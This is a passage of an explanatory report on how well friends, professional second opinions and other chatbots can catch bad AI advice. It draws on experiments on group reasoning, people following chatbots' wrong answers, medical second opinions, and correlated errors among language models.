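A much larger study found a smaller gain. In *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021), 1,579 people tried the task alone, discussed it in one of 500 online chats and then answered again. The share who got it right rose from 11% to 33%. In a pilot with 18 groups of volunteers from a university psychology department, it rose from 19% to 57%. The volunteers wrote more messages than the paid online workers who made up the rest of the sample, so effort may explain part of the difference. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without discussion, so some of the gain may come from having a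 second try.

In 44% of the groups that ended with the right answer, no member had found it alone, so discussion can produce a right answer as well as spread one. But some people who had solved the task probably failed to persuade their groups. If 11% of people solve it alone, about 30% of groups of three will include at least one of them. If all those groups had adopted the right answer and made up the other 56% of successful groups, more than half of all groups would have succeeded.

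The puzzle also shows how a peer check can fail. If a chatbot wrongly answers "A and 4", a friend who glances at the screen will often approve, because he would have given that answer himself for the same reason.

### The better argument or the more confident speaker

Groups may do well on such puzzles because people recognise a good argument, or because those who have the right answer are more confident and the others give in. If confidence is what persuades people, a friend with the right answer has little chance against a chatbot that states its mistakes as firmly as its correct answers.

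To separate the two explanations, Trouche and colleagues gave people written arguments with no sign of how confident the writer was. In one experiment, 42 students in Paris solved three short problems, including this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? The ball costs five cents. The tempting answer, ten cents, is wrong because the bat alone would then cost $1.10.

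After each problem, the students read an argument from an earlier participant. Students with a wrong answer switched in 18 of the 40 cases where they read an argument for the right one. Students with the right answer switched in none of the 35 cases where they read an argument for the wrong one.

A second experiment used a harder problem. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, married Paul is looking at her. Most people say it's impossible to tell. Of 166 people who had given that wrong answer, 39% switched after reading an argument for the right one. The most confident were as likely to switch as the least confident.

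The argument didn't persuade people through its wording. When the researchers changed the question so that the same argument no longer worked, only one of 26 people who had answered correctly accepted the argument.

The researchers then had students in Switzerland discuss the problem face to face. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In all 11 groups where at least one member had solved the problem alone, the group adopted that answer, although in four of them someone with a wrong answer was more confident. The researchers excluded another group, which had a solver but rejected the answer because widowers may count as neither married nor unmarried. Working alone again, 39% of the students applied what they had learned to solve two new problems with a similar structure.

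Confidence mattered more in a problem the researchers gave to ten-year-olds. A stamp collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He makes €20, but many people say €10, because they think he loses €10 when he buys the stamp back. Only eight of the 13 groups with a solver adopted the right answer. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the solvers could do the sum but couldn't explain what was wrong with the reasoning behind €10. A friend who disagrees with a chatbot has the same difficulty, since the chatbot has usually given a plausible reason for its answer.

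A confident wrong answer can prevail even in mathematics. In an experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek with easy problems, the more confident member of a pair was wrong in 12 cases, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. In *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, Aramovich and Larson (2013) point out that few researchers had watched whether members with the right answer demonstrate it. According to Trouche and colleagues, Aramovich and Larson found that people who were alone in having the right answer sometimes kept quiet because they weren't sure of it.

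### What makes an answer demonstrable

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin developed the standard account of when the truth wins in a group. He and Ellis (1986) contrasted judgments, such as guessing how much someone will like a film, with problems that have "a demonstrably correct answer within a verbal or mathematical conceptual system". An answer is demonstrable under four conditions:

- the group shares a system for deciding what is correct, such as arithmetic or logic
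- the group has enough information to find the answer
- members who don't have the answer know enough to recognise it when somebody explains it
- the member who has the answer has the ability, motivation and time to show why it is right

The bat-and-ball problem meets the first three conditions among adults who can add. Other experiments asked questions that didn't, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, or Carro and colleagues' questions about unfamiliar science. Trouche and colleagues describe a study in which discussion made 13-year-olds worse at a physics problem, because they didn't yet have the concept they needed to recognise the right answer.

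The fourth condition creates a problem for people who get their answers from AI, because someone who copies a right answer from a chatbot may be unable to defend it. In the experiments on written arguments, the people who never switched to a wrong answer had mostly worked out the right one themselves. A friend could easily persuade a user who has only copied "five cents" that the answer is ten.

### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

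Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people respond when a chatbot gets such problems wrong. They gave people seven reasoning problems similar to the bat-and-ball problem. Some worked alone, while others could consult ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each problem, with a short explanation.

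In the first experiment, 238 of 359 participants could use the chatbot, and they consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

Their third experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether motivation would help. Some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every problem whether they were right.

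| | Followed the chatbot's right answers | Followed its wrong answers | Correct without the chatbot | Correct when the chatbot was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 93% | 80% | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 88% | 80% | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 92% | 58% | 64% | 81% | 46% |

The last two columns include problems on which people had access to the chatbot but didn't ask it.

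Payment and feedback made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People given both rejected 42% of the wrong answers, compared with 20% for people given neither, and followed slightly more of the right ones. If 20% of a chatbot's answers were wrong, about 14% of the answers they accepted would be wrong, compared with 19% for the other group. Seeing a peer's bare verdict in the film review experiment produced a smaller improvement. Even with payment and feedback, people were correct 46% of the time when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64% when they had no chatbot.

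The 80% figure overstates how much the chatbot misled people. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and people without it got 54% of the problems wrong. Some who "followed" it had probably made the same mistake themselves before seeing its answer. If the problems on which people consulted it were typical, it still had a large effect, turning roughly a quarter of their answers from right to wrong.

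The chatbot also made people too confident. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77% among those who had it and 65% among those who didn't. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so those who had it were only about five percentage points more accurate. People who saw more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

Across the experiments, wrong answers harmed people less if they scored higher on a short reasoning test, and more if they trusted AI more. A friend who is good at puzzles and sceptical of chatbots is therefore a better choice for checking this kind of answer.

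Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, so their experiment can't show which helped. Another study suggests feedback is important. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discuss five of them with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. With feedback after each conversation, people trusted the chatbot 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time if it had always been right and 48% of the time if it had always been wrong.

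Jones and colleagues also found that arguments for right answers had little advantage over arguments for wrong ones, which seems to conflict with the experiments on written arguments. The chatbot was more persuasive when arguing for a right answer only if people were already very confident in their own answer. This may be because many of the questions were about physics, where a layperson may be unable to recognise a correct explanation. It may also be because a chatbot can defend a wrong answer better than a student can. In the last experiment, people trusted chatbot advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. A friend who argues against a chatbot may therefore need a clearer argument than the chatbot's.

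### When a friend checks a wrong puzzle answer

In the small experiment by Natali and colleagues, wrong answers to logic puzzles misled teams less often than students working alone. This experiment comes closest to combining discussion with a chatbot's mistakes. No larger experiment seems to have given people a wrong chatbot answer to a problem like the card task and then had them discuss it with a peer.

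The trivia teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* also discussed questions among themselves before they saw answers from two AIs. They gave up a right answer for a wrong AI suggestion in only 1.7% of cases, and in 5.5% they reached a right answer that neither they nor the AIs had started with. But the teams were made up of 23 experienced quiz players, who knew far more about the questions than a typical friend would.

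The separate experiments allow a rough estimate of the effect of consulting one friend. Suppose a chatbot gives a user the tempting wrong answer to a bat-and-ball problem.

| What the friend does | Chance that the friend gets it right | Wrong answers corrected if 45% of users accept the friend's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem first | 46% | 21% |
| Sees the chatbot's answer first | at most 20% | at most 9% |

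The friend's chances come from the first Wharton experiment, and the 45% comes from the students in Paris who read a single written argument. A conversation might persuade more users, since the friend can answer objections. But even if every user accepted a correct argument, a friend who saw the chatbot's answer first would correct at most a fifth of its mistakes.

Only about one person in nine solves the card task alone, so asking a single friend would seldom help. Asking three friends separately would give about a 30% chance that at least one solves it. The user would then have to listen to that friend's reasons instead of counting votes, because the other two would probably agree with the chatbot.

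### Which everyday advice works like a puzzle

Few people ask chatbots to solve logic puzzles about vowels and even numbers. The advice they do ask for varies greatly in how easily a peer could show that it is wrong.

| Advice | How a peer could show that it is wrong | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two funds costs less | Work out the fees on the amount invested | Very little, if someone thinks to combine both fees |
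| A court case that supports a claim | Search for the case and read it | Free databases are incomplete, and judgments are hard to read |
| The usual starting dose of a drug | Look it up in a reliable reference | Reasoning alone can't produce the figure |
| What a headache or rash means | Rarely possible without an examination or test | Peers lack the information and may not recognise a correct explanation |
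| Whether house prices will fall | Not possible in advance | The outcome depends on events that haven't happened |
| Who was at fault in a quarrel | Point out a missing fact or a contradiction | People may not agree on what is fair |

Looking up an answer, unlike proving it, doesn't require understanding why it is right. To confirm in a pharmacist's reference book that the labetalol dose is 100 mg, the user and a friend only have to trust the book and read the right entry. People who would never solve the card task can still check an answer this way.

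A piece of advice can also mix claims that a peer can check with claims that nobody can. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that saving £200 a month for 20 years at 5% interest will give her £150,000. Her brother can show her with a calculator that she would have about £82,000. If the chatbot had given the correct total, he could have confirmed it, but neither of them could know whether she would earn 5%. She might hear "the numbers are right" as approval of the whole plan, so he should tell her which part he checked.

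## Professional second opinions and the conditions for pooling judgments

A friend can seldom tell what a headache or a rash means, because that usually takes an examination or a test. A second doctor can examine the patient again. Several studies have measured what patients gain from a second opinion, and others have worked out when several opinions are better than one.

### How often a second doctor disagrees

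*Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such and colleagues, 2017) compared the referral and final diagnoses of 286 patients whom primary care clinicians had referred to the Mayo Clinic, a US academic medical centre, in 2009 and 2010. The two diagnoses were the same in 12% of cases. In 66%, the final diagnosis was more precise, as when "stomach pain" becomes "gallstones" (a made-up example). In 21%, it was distinctly different.

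The one-in-five misdiagnosis figure comes from patients referred for a second opinion, so it does not apply to patients in general. According to Mayo Clinic, physicians often recommend a second opinion because the symptoms are unusual or the condition is complex. The sample therefore excluded patients whose condition was obvious, such as those with an ordinary sore throat.

Patients who seek a second opinion themselves get a changed diagnosis less often. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies. In the two with comparable figures, the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 50% and 57% of cases and changed it in 13% and 15%. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* reports that about 10% of patients in that field get a new diagnosis, with the share ranging from 2% to 60% across specialties.

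Second opinions change the treatment more often than the diagnosis. Most of the figures below appear in *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026), a review of 60 publications on cancer patients.

| Patients | Diagnosis changed | Treatment changed |
|---|---|---|
| US national second-opinion programme, all specialties (6,791 people) | 15% | 37% |
| Cancer and blood disease patients in the same programme (588) | 5% | 27% |
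| Dutch lung cancer patients (188) | 9% | 37% |

*Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany* reports that specialists confirmed only a third of the original treatment recommendations, most of which were for knee, spine, hip or shoulder problems. Doctors can agree on what is wrong with a knee and still disagree about whether to operate. People also often ask chatbots what to do, so even a professional who disagrees with the advice may have a different preference rather than have found an error.

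Who asks for the second opinion also matters. Jahanzeb describes a study of 684 men with prostate biopsies in which reviewers changed the diagnosis in 41% of cases when a urologist had asked for the review and 25% when the patient had. Urologists seem to have been better than patients at identifying doubtful cases. When laypeople could ask a peer about an AI's verdicts on film reviews, they asked about the incorrect verdicts barely more often than they would have by chance.

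Greenfield and colleagues write in the abstract of their review that a discrepancy could have had a major impact on the patient in "up to 58%" of cases, but this figure is actually a share of discrepancies. It comes from the Dutch lung cancer study, where 53 of 91 discrepancies were that serious. As a share of the study's 188 patients, the figure is 28%.

### Whether the second doctor is right

Most of these studies count disagreements but don't establish which opinion was correct. Van Such and colleagues used the clinic's own diagnosis as the final one, and it could have been wrong. None of the studies that Greenfield and colleagues reviewed examined unintended consequences of a second opinion, such as delayed treatment or a second doctor overturning a correct diagnosis.

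Jahanzeb reports a survey of 238 prostate cancer patients in which urologists recommended surgery in 71% of first opinions and 91% of second opinions, including for low-risk disease. Some low-risk prostate cancers need only monitoring, so the second opinions weren't necessarily better.

Studies that judge second opinions against an outside standard give better evidence. In a German study of 164 patients with breast or gynaecological cancers, 35% of the first consultations did not follow treatment guidelines, and the second opinion improved the plan in 57% of cases. In a US study, specialists reread breast images for 147 patients who had no cancer diagnosis. They disagreed with the first reading for 47% of the lesions, and the first reading had missed 35% of the cancers that doctors later diagnosed. Second opinions from specialists therefore catch real errors, but fewer than the share of changed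 opinions suggests.

When two doctors disagree, the patient still doesn't know which advice to follow. A German surgeon or specialist interviewed for *Physicians' Perspectives on the Implementation of the Second Opinion Directive in Germany* said that "in the end, the patient cannot judge who is right". In the German orthopaedic programme, most patients chose the treatment that the second doctor recommended. They may have been right to, but a second opinion is not better just because it came later.

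Second opinions also make people more confident. In the US national programme, 87% of patients felt more confident in their diagnosis or treatment afterwards. A good part of that confidence is justified when a specialist has examined the patient and agrees with the first doctor, but it is harder to say how much without knowing how often the second doctor was right.

### When several diagnoses are better than one

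Patients usually have to choose between two opinions, but researchers can combine them. Kurvers and colleagues (2016) used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, they simulated groups and combined the doctors' separate judgments by taking either the majority's diagnosis or that of the most confident doctor. The group did better than its best member only if the doctors were about equally accurate. If their accuracy differed too much, the group did worse than the best doctor alone.

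Suppose three doctors are each right 80% of the time and err independently. At least two of them, and so the majority, will be right 90% of the time. If two of the three are right only 60% of the time, the majority is right 74% of the time. The patient would then do better to ask only the best doctor, who is still right 80% of the time, because the two weaker doctors outvote the best one too often.

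Pooling judgments among equals can make up for a lack of specialist training. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, combined the lists of possible diagnoses that physicians and medical students had written separately for online cases. Groups as small as two were more accurate than individual physicians, and accuracy kept rising as groups grew to nine. Groups of non-specialists were also more accurate than individual specialists working on cases in their own field.

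These findings are encouraging about pooling judgments, but they provide little evidence about whether an answer is more likely to be right when several people approve it. The doctors in both studies were trained, and each had looked at the case without knowing what the others thought. Three friends looking at a chatbot's answer don't have that training, and they don't form their opinions independently.

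### Partners who tell each other how sure they are

Two people can also combine their judgments by talking. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, briefly showed pairs of people two displays, each with six striped patches. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person said which display contained that patch. If they disagreed, they discussed it until they had a joint answer.

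Bahrami and colleagues measured each person's sensitivity, meaning how reliably they could pick the right display as the difference in contrast grew. If partners tell each other accurately how confident they are, and nothing more, the best they can do together is

pair's sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

where s₁ and s₂ are the two individual sensitivities. Two equally sensitive people can therefore be about 41% more sensitive together than alone. But if one partner's sensitivity is less than about 40% of the other's, the formula puts the pair below its better member, even though both report their confidence honestly. The weaker partner is sometimes sure of a wrong answer, and the pair gives that confidence as much credit as the better partner's.

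The results fitted the formula. In the first experiment, 15 pairs of similarly able partners did better together than the better partner did alone. In the second, Bahrami and colleagues secretly blurred one partner's view with visual noise. On average, these unequal pairs did no better than the partner with the clearer view, and most of those below the 40% mark did worse.

Two more experiments tested what the conversation contributed. Pairs who could share only their choices did no better than their better member, even though they were told the right answer after every trial. Pairs who could talk did better than their better member, even though they were never told the right answer. This suggests that a peer checking advice is more useful when they say "I'd say it's fine, but I'm guessing" than when they just say "it's fine".

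Each participant in Bahrami and colleagues' study had also seen the display themselves and made their own errors. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the people whose discussion added nothing had all read the same debate. A friend who reads the chatbot's answer off the user's phone is in much the same position as they were.

### When the more confident person is wrong

Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, showed that combining two people's answers can beat the better of the two even if they never talk. He had 38 people do the same visual task alone and rate their confidence. He then paired them on paper and took the answer given with more confidence. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair.

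In another analysis, he used comparisons of lines and shapes, including many that most people get wrong.

| Answer used | Right, on items most people get right | Right, on items most people get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The better member's | 82% | 27% |
| The more confident partner's | 86% | 20% |
| The less confident partner's | 79% | 32% |

On the misleading items, following the more confident partner was worse than always following either one. The same happens with general knowledge. If two people disagree about whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

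Koriat's explanation is that people draw on much the same impressions, and feel sure when the ones that come to mind all support the same answer. For example, most of what people know about Sydney makes it seem like a capital. Confidence therefore tracks how many other people would give the same answer, so it is a good guide to the truth only when most people are right. *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015) develops the idea further.

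Some bad AI advice sounds right, such as the tempting but wrong answer to a reasoning puzzle, or a recommendation to choose the fund with the lower management fee when the investor is paying in only a small amount. A friend will confidently approve such advice. The user can't protect himself by trusting hesitant friends instead, because that would make his decisions worse on most questions, and he seldom knows in advance which questions are the exceptions.

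### Three friends who approve

If one friend's approval is weak evidence, a user might ask more friends. Take the weak peer from the first section, who objects to 30% of bad advice and 20% of good advice, and suppose that 20% of all advice is bad. One such friend's approval lowers the risk from 20% to 18%. If three friends approve and their errors are independent, each approval counts separately, and the risk is

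0.20 × 0.70³ / (0.20 × 0.70³ + 0.80 × 0.80³) = 0.0686 / 0.4782 ≈ 14%

If the three always judge alike, the second and third approvals add nothing.

| Who approves | Risk that the advice is bad |
|---|---|
| Nobody asked | 20% |
| One friend | 18% |
| Three friends who always judge alike | 18% |
| Three friends who judge alike half of the time and otherwise independently | 17% |
| Three friends who err independently | 14% |

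Friends' judgments are probably only partly independent, because friends often have similar schooling, read similar news and see the same wording on the same screen.

Even when friends judge independently, each one's approval lowers the risk of bad advice only a little. Approval from a single strong checker, who objects to 80% of bad advice and 10% of good, lowers it to about 5%. Matching that would take independent approvals from twelve friends who are weak checkers, and good advice has only a 7% chance of getting all twelve.

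### Why a vote can make things worse

Following the majority works badly when most checkers miss most errors, but a user who asks twelve friends may be tempted to do it because somebody will nearly always object. The next table again assumes that the friends are weak checkers who err independently.

| Friends voting | Bad advice the majority objects to | Good advice the majority objects to | All answers judged correctly | Risk after the majority approves |
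|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 70% | 18% |
| 3 | 22% | 10% | 76% | 18% |
| 5 | 16% | 6% | 79% | 18% |
| 11 | 8% | 1% | 81% | 19% |

Each friend is more likely to approve a bad answer than to object to it, so adding friends to the vote makes the majority more likely to approve bad answers. Approval by a majority of eleven friends is weaker evidence that an answer is good than approval by one friend. The majority still judges more answers correctly overall than one friend does, but only because most advice is good and the majority approves nearly everything.

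Adding weak voters to a good checker does even more damage. Suppose a user asks a pharmacist with the strong checker's rates and two weak friends, then follows the majority. The pharmacist alone would object to 80% of the bad advice, but the majority would object to only 43%, because the two friends can outvote the pharmacist.

If most of the eleven friends object, the advice is bad 63% of the time, but this would happen with only about one answer in forty. A single objection among several approvals is far more common, and the objector's reason is then more useful than the vote count, as with the card puzzle.

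### Friends who ask a chatbot

A friend who doesn't know the answer may well ask a chatbot. If it is the same chatbot and it gives the same answer, the user has heard one opinion twice. The friend may not mention the source, or may have got the answer from a chatbot weeks ago and forgotten where it came from.

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that when a model answers the same question many times, its answers can agree strongly and still be wrong, because on some questions most of its attempts converge on the same mistake. People show a milder version of this. When Koriat had the same participants judge the same lines and shapes a week apart, their two sets of decisions correlated at 0.63, compared with 0.02 between two different people. Asking the same source again can still be worthwhile because a changed answer means at least one of the two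 is wrong, but the user learns very little if the answer stays the same.

A chatbot from another company is less useful as a second opinion than people might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a set answered by 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the three wrong options. The more accurate two models were, the more often their mistakes coincided, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

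Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Together they provide about as much information as 1.4 independent judges, according to the formula the paper uses, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, here 0.56. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since models that answered those questions correctly would all be marked wrong.

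The effect on a user who consults two chatbots follows from a formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply to pairs of models. If two models err at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both err is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest is the extra overlap from shared mistakes. Suppose two chatbots each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong.

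| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Risk that an answer they agree on is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 6% |
| 0.21 (ten judges built from five smaller models in Hossain and colleagues' study) | 7% | 10% |
| 0.56 (the three leading models) | 13% | 15% |
| 1 (the same chatbot giving the same answer) | 20% | 20% |

If a second leading chatbot agreed, the risk would fall from 20% to 15%. That is a much smaller drop than if the two chatbots erred independently, but a larger one than agreement from a weak friend, which would lower the risk to 18%. These figures are illustrative because the correlations come from grading replies, not from giving advice. They also leave out errors that no model can catch because the user forgot to mention the same symptom to both chatbots.

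Choosing a chatbot from a different model family may not help either. Gorbett and colleagues used internal signals from 15 models, rather than their written answers, to infer which claims each model treated as true. Errors were less correlated between families than within them. But the share of false claims that both models treated as true was 8.9% for pairs from different families, compared with 9.8% or 8.4% for pairs from the same family, depending on the method. The models' accuracy mattered at least as much as how different they were from each other.

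In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of the models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user has no way of knowing which one.

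Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, and attribute this to the models' shared errors. The models' unequal ability must also be part of the reason, since the weakest were right less than 60% of the time, and Kurvers and colleagues' doctors lost accuracy in the same way. Voting was still better than picking a model at random, since the 15 models averaged about 75% and the majority vote scored almost ten points higher.

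Agreement between chatbots is therefore evidence that an answer is right when their mistakes differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues this with a model of consensus in which the right answer easily gets the most votes if the wrong answers scatter. But some mistakes are common to every chatbot on the panel, and agreement can't reveal those. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models confidently make some of the same mistakes, though its sample was too small to be conclusive.

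### What a professional adds

A professional differs from a friend in more than knowledge.

| | Professional | Friend |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Training, and experience of similar cases | Usually no more than the user has |
| Fresh look at the facts | Can examine, order tests and ask what the chatbot never asked | Usually sees only the chatbot's answer, but may know facts the user left out |
| Independence from the first answer | Partial, since the professional often knows what the first one said | Weak if the friend reads the chatbot's answer first or asks a chatbot too |
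| Accountability | A licence, professional rules and legal liability | The friendship |
| Cost and access | Fees, waiting times and sometimes insurance rules | Free, and often available the same evening |

A professional's fresh look at the problem may matter as much as their knowledge. A doctor who examines the patient can find a stiff neck that the patient never mentioned to the chatbot. So a user who shows a professional only a screenshot of the chat loses part of the value of a second opinion.

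Professionals who give second opinions are less independent than patients may assume. Jahanzeb describes interviews with 26 Dutch cancer specialists, who avoided telling patients about minor disagreements in order to protect their relationship with the referring doctor. When they agreed with a bleak first opinion, they felt constrained by the risk of taking away the patient's hope. A friend does much the same when softening an objection to spare someone's feelings.

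Forming a view before seeing the first answer makes professionals harder to mislead, but it can also lead them to reject correct advice. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, combined six studies in which more than 300 medical professionals made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis, and then made a final decision. When the AI disagreed, they kept their own diagnosis 72% of the time. The AI was right in about 80% of cases, and ignoring it when it was right was a bigger problem than following it when it was wrong. Accuracy still rose by about 3.5 percentage points in the pooled results (the abstract gives 2). A doctor might similarly dismiss a correct chatbot suggestion that a patient brings in.

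The main weakness of professional second opinions is access. According to Jahanzeb, 79% of patients in a Japanese hospital survey were willing to get a second opinion on a cancer diagnosis, but only 1.6% of more than 2.6 million Japanese cancer patients did so. In a German study, 94% of patients wanted the option, but only 20% knew they had it. Uninsured patients in Australia and the US were less likely to get a second opinion. Most people get only one professional opinion even on cancer, and they are surely less likely to pay for a second opinion on a chatbot's advice about something minor like heartburn.

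### Friends as a route to a professional

The best reasons to ask a friend are that it's free, that the friend may know about the user's ulcer or his brother's earlier loan, and that the friend can tell him to see someone who knows more. None of these depends on the friend's ability to detect bad advice.

In ordinary medical care, Greenfield and colleagues found that family members or friends had encouraged some patients to seek a second opinion. In an Israeli survey, *Seeking a second medical opinion*, 33% of 344 people who had sought one chose the specialist on the recommendation of a friend or relative, while 17% relied on their family doctor's recommendation and 8% on information from the internet. These figures show that people listen to friends about whom to see, but not whether the friends chose good doctors or how many people stayed at home because a friend told them not to worry.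 Experiments in which a friend hears AI advice and then urges the user to see a professional are hard to find.

How much this could help depends on what prompts the friend to speak up. Suppose a user gets 1,000 answers about medicines, of which 200 are bad, and calls a pharmacist only when a friend who is a weak checker objects to the answer itself. The friend objects to 60 of the bad answers and 160 of the good ones. If the pharmacist has the strong checker's rates and errs independently of the friend, the pharmacist catches 48 bad answers in those 220 calls. If the user instead chose 220 answers at random, the pharmacist would catch about 35. Even with the friend's help, 152 of the 200 bad answers still get through, 140 of them because the friend didn't object.

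A friend can also judge the stakes instead of the answer. He can see that a wrong dose of labetalol could be dangerous without knowing the right starting dose. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 answers involve a dose for a new drug, that 20 of those are bad, and that the friend says "ring the pharmacist" for all 100. The pharmacist would then catch 16 of the 20. If the friend spoke up only when a dose looked wrong to him, the pharmacist would check about six of the bad doses and catch about five.
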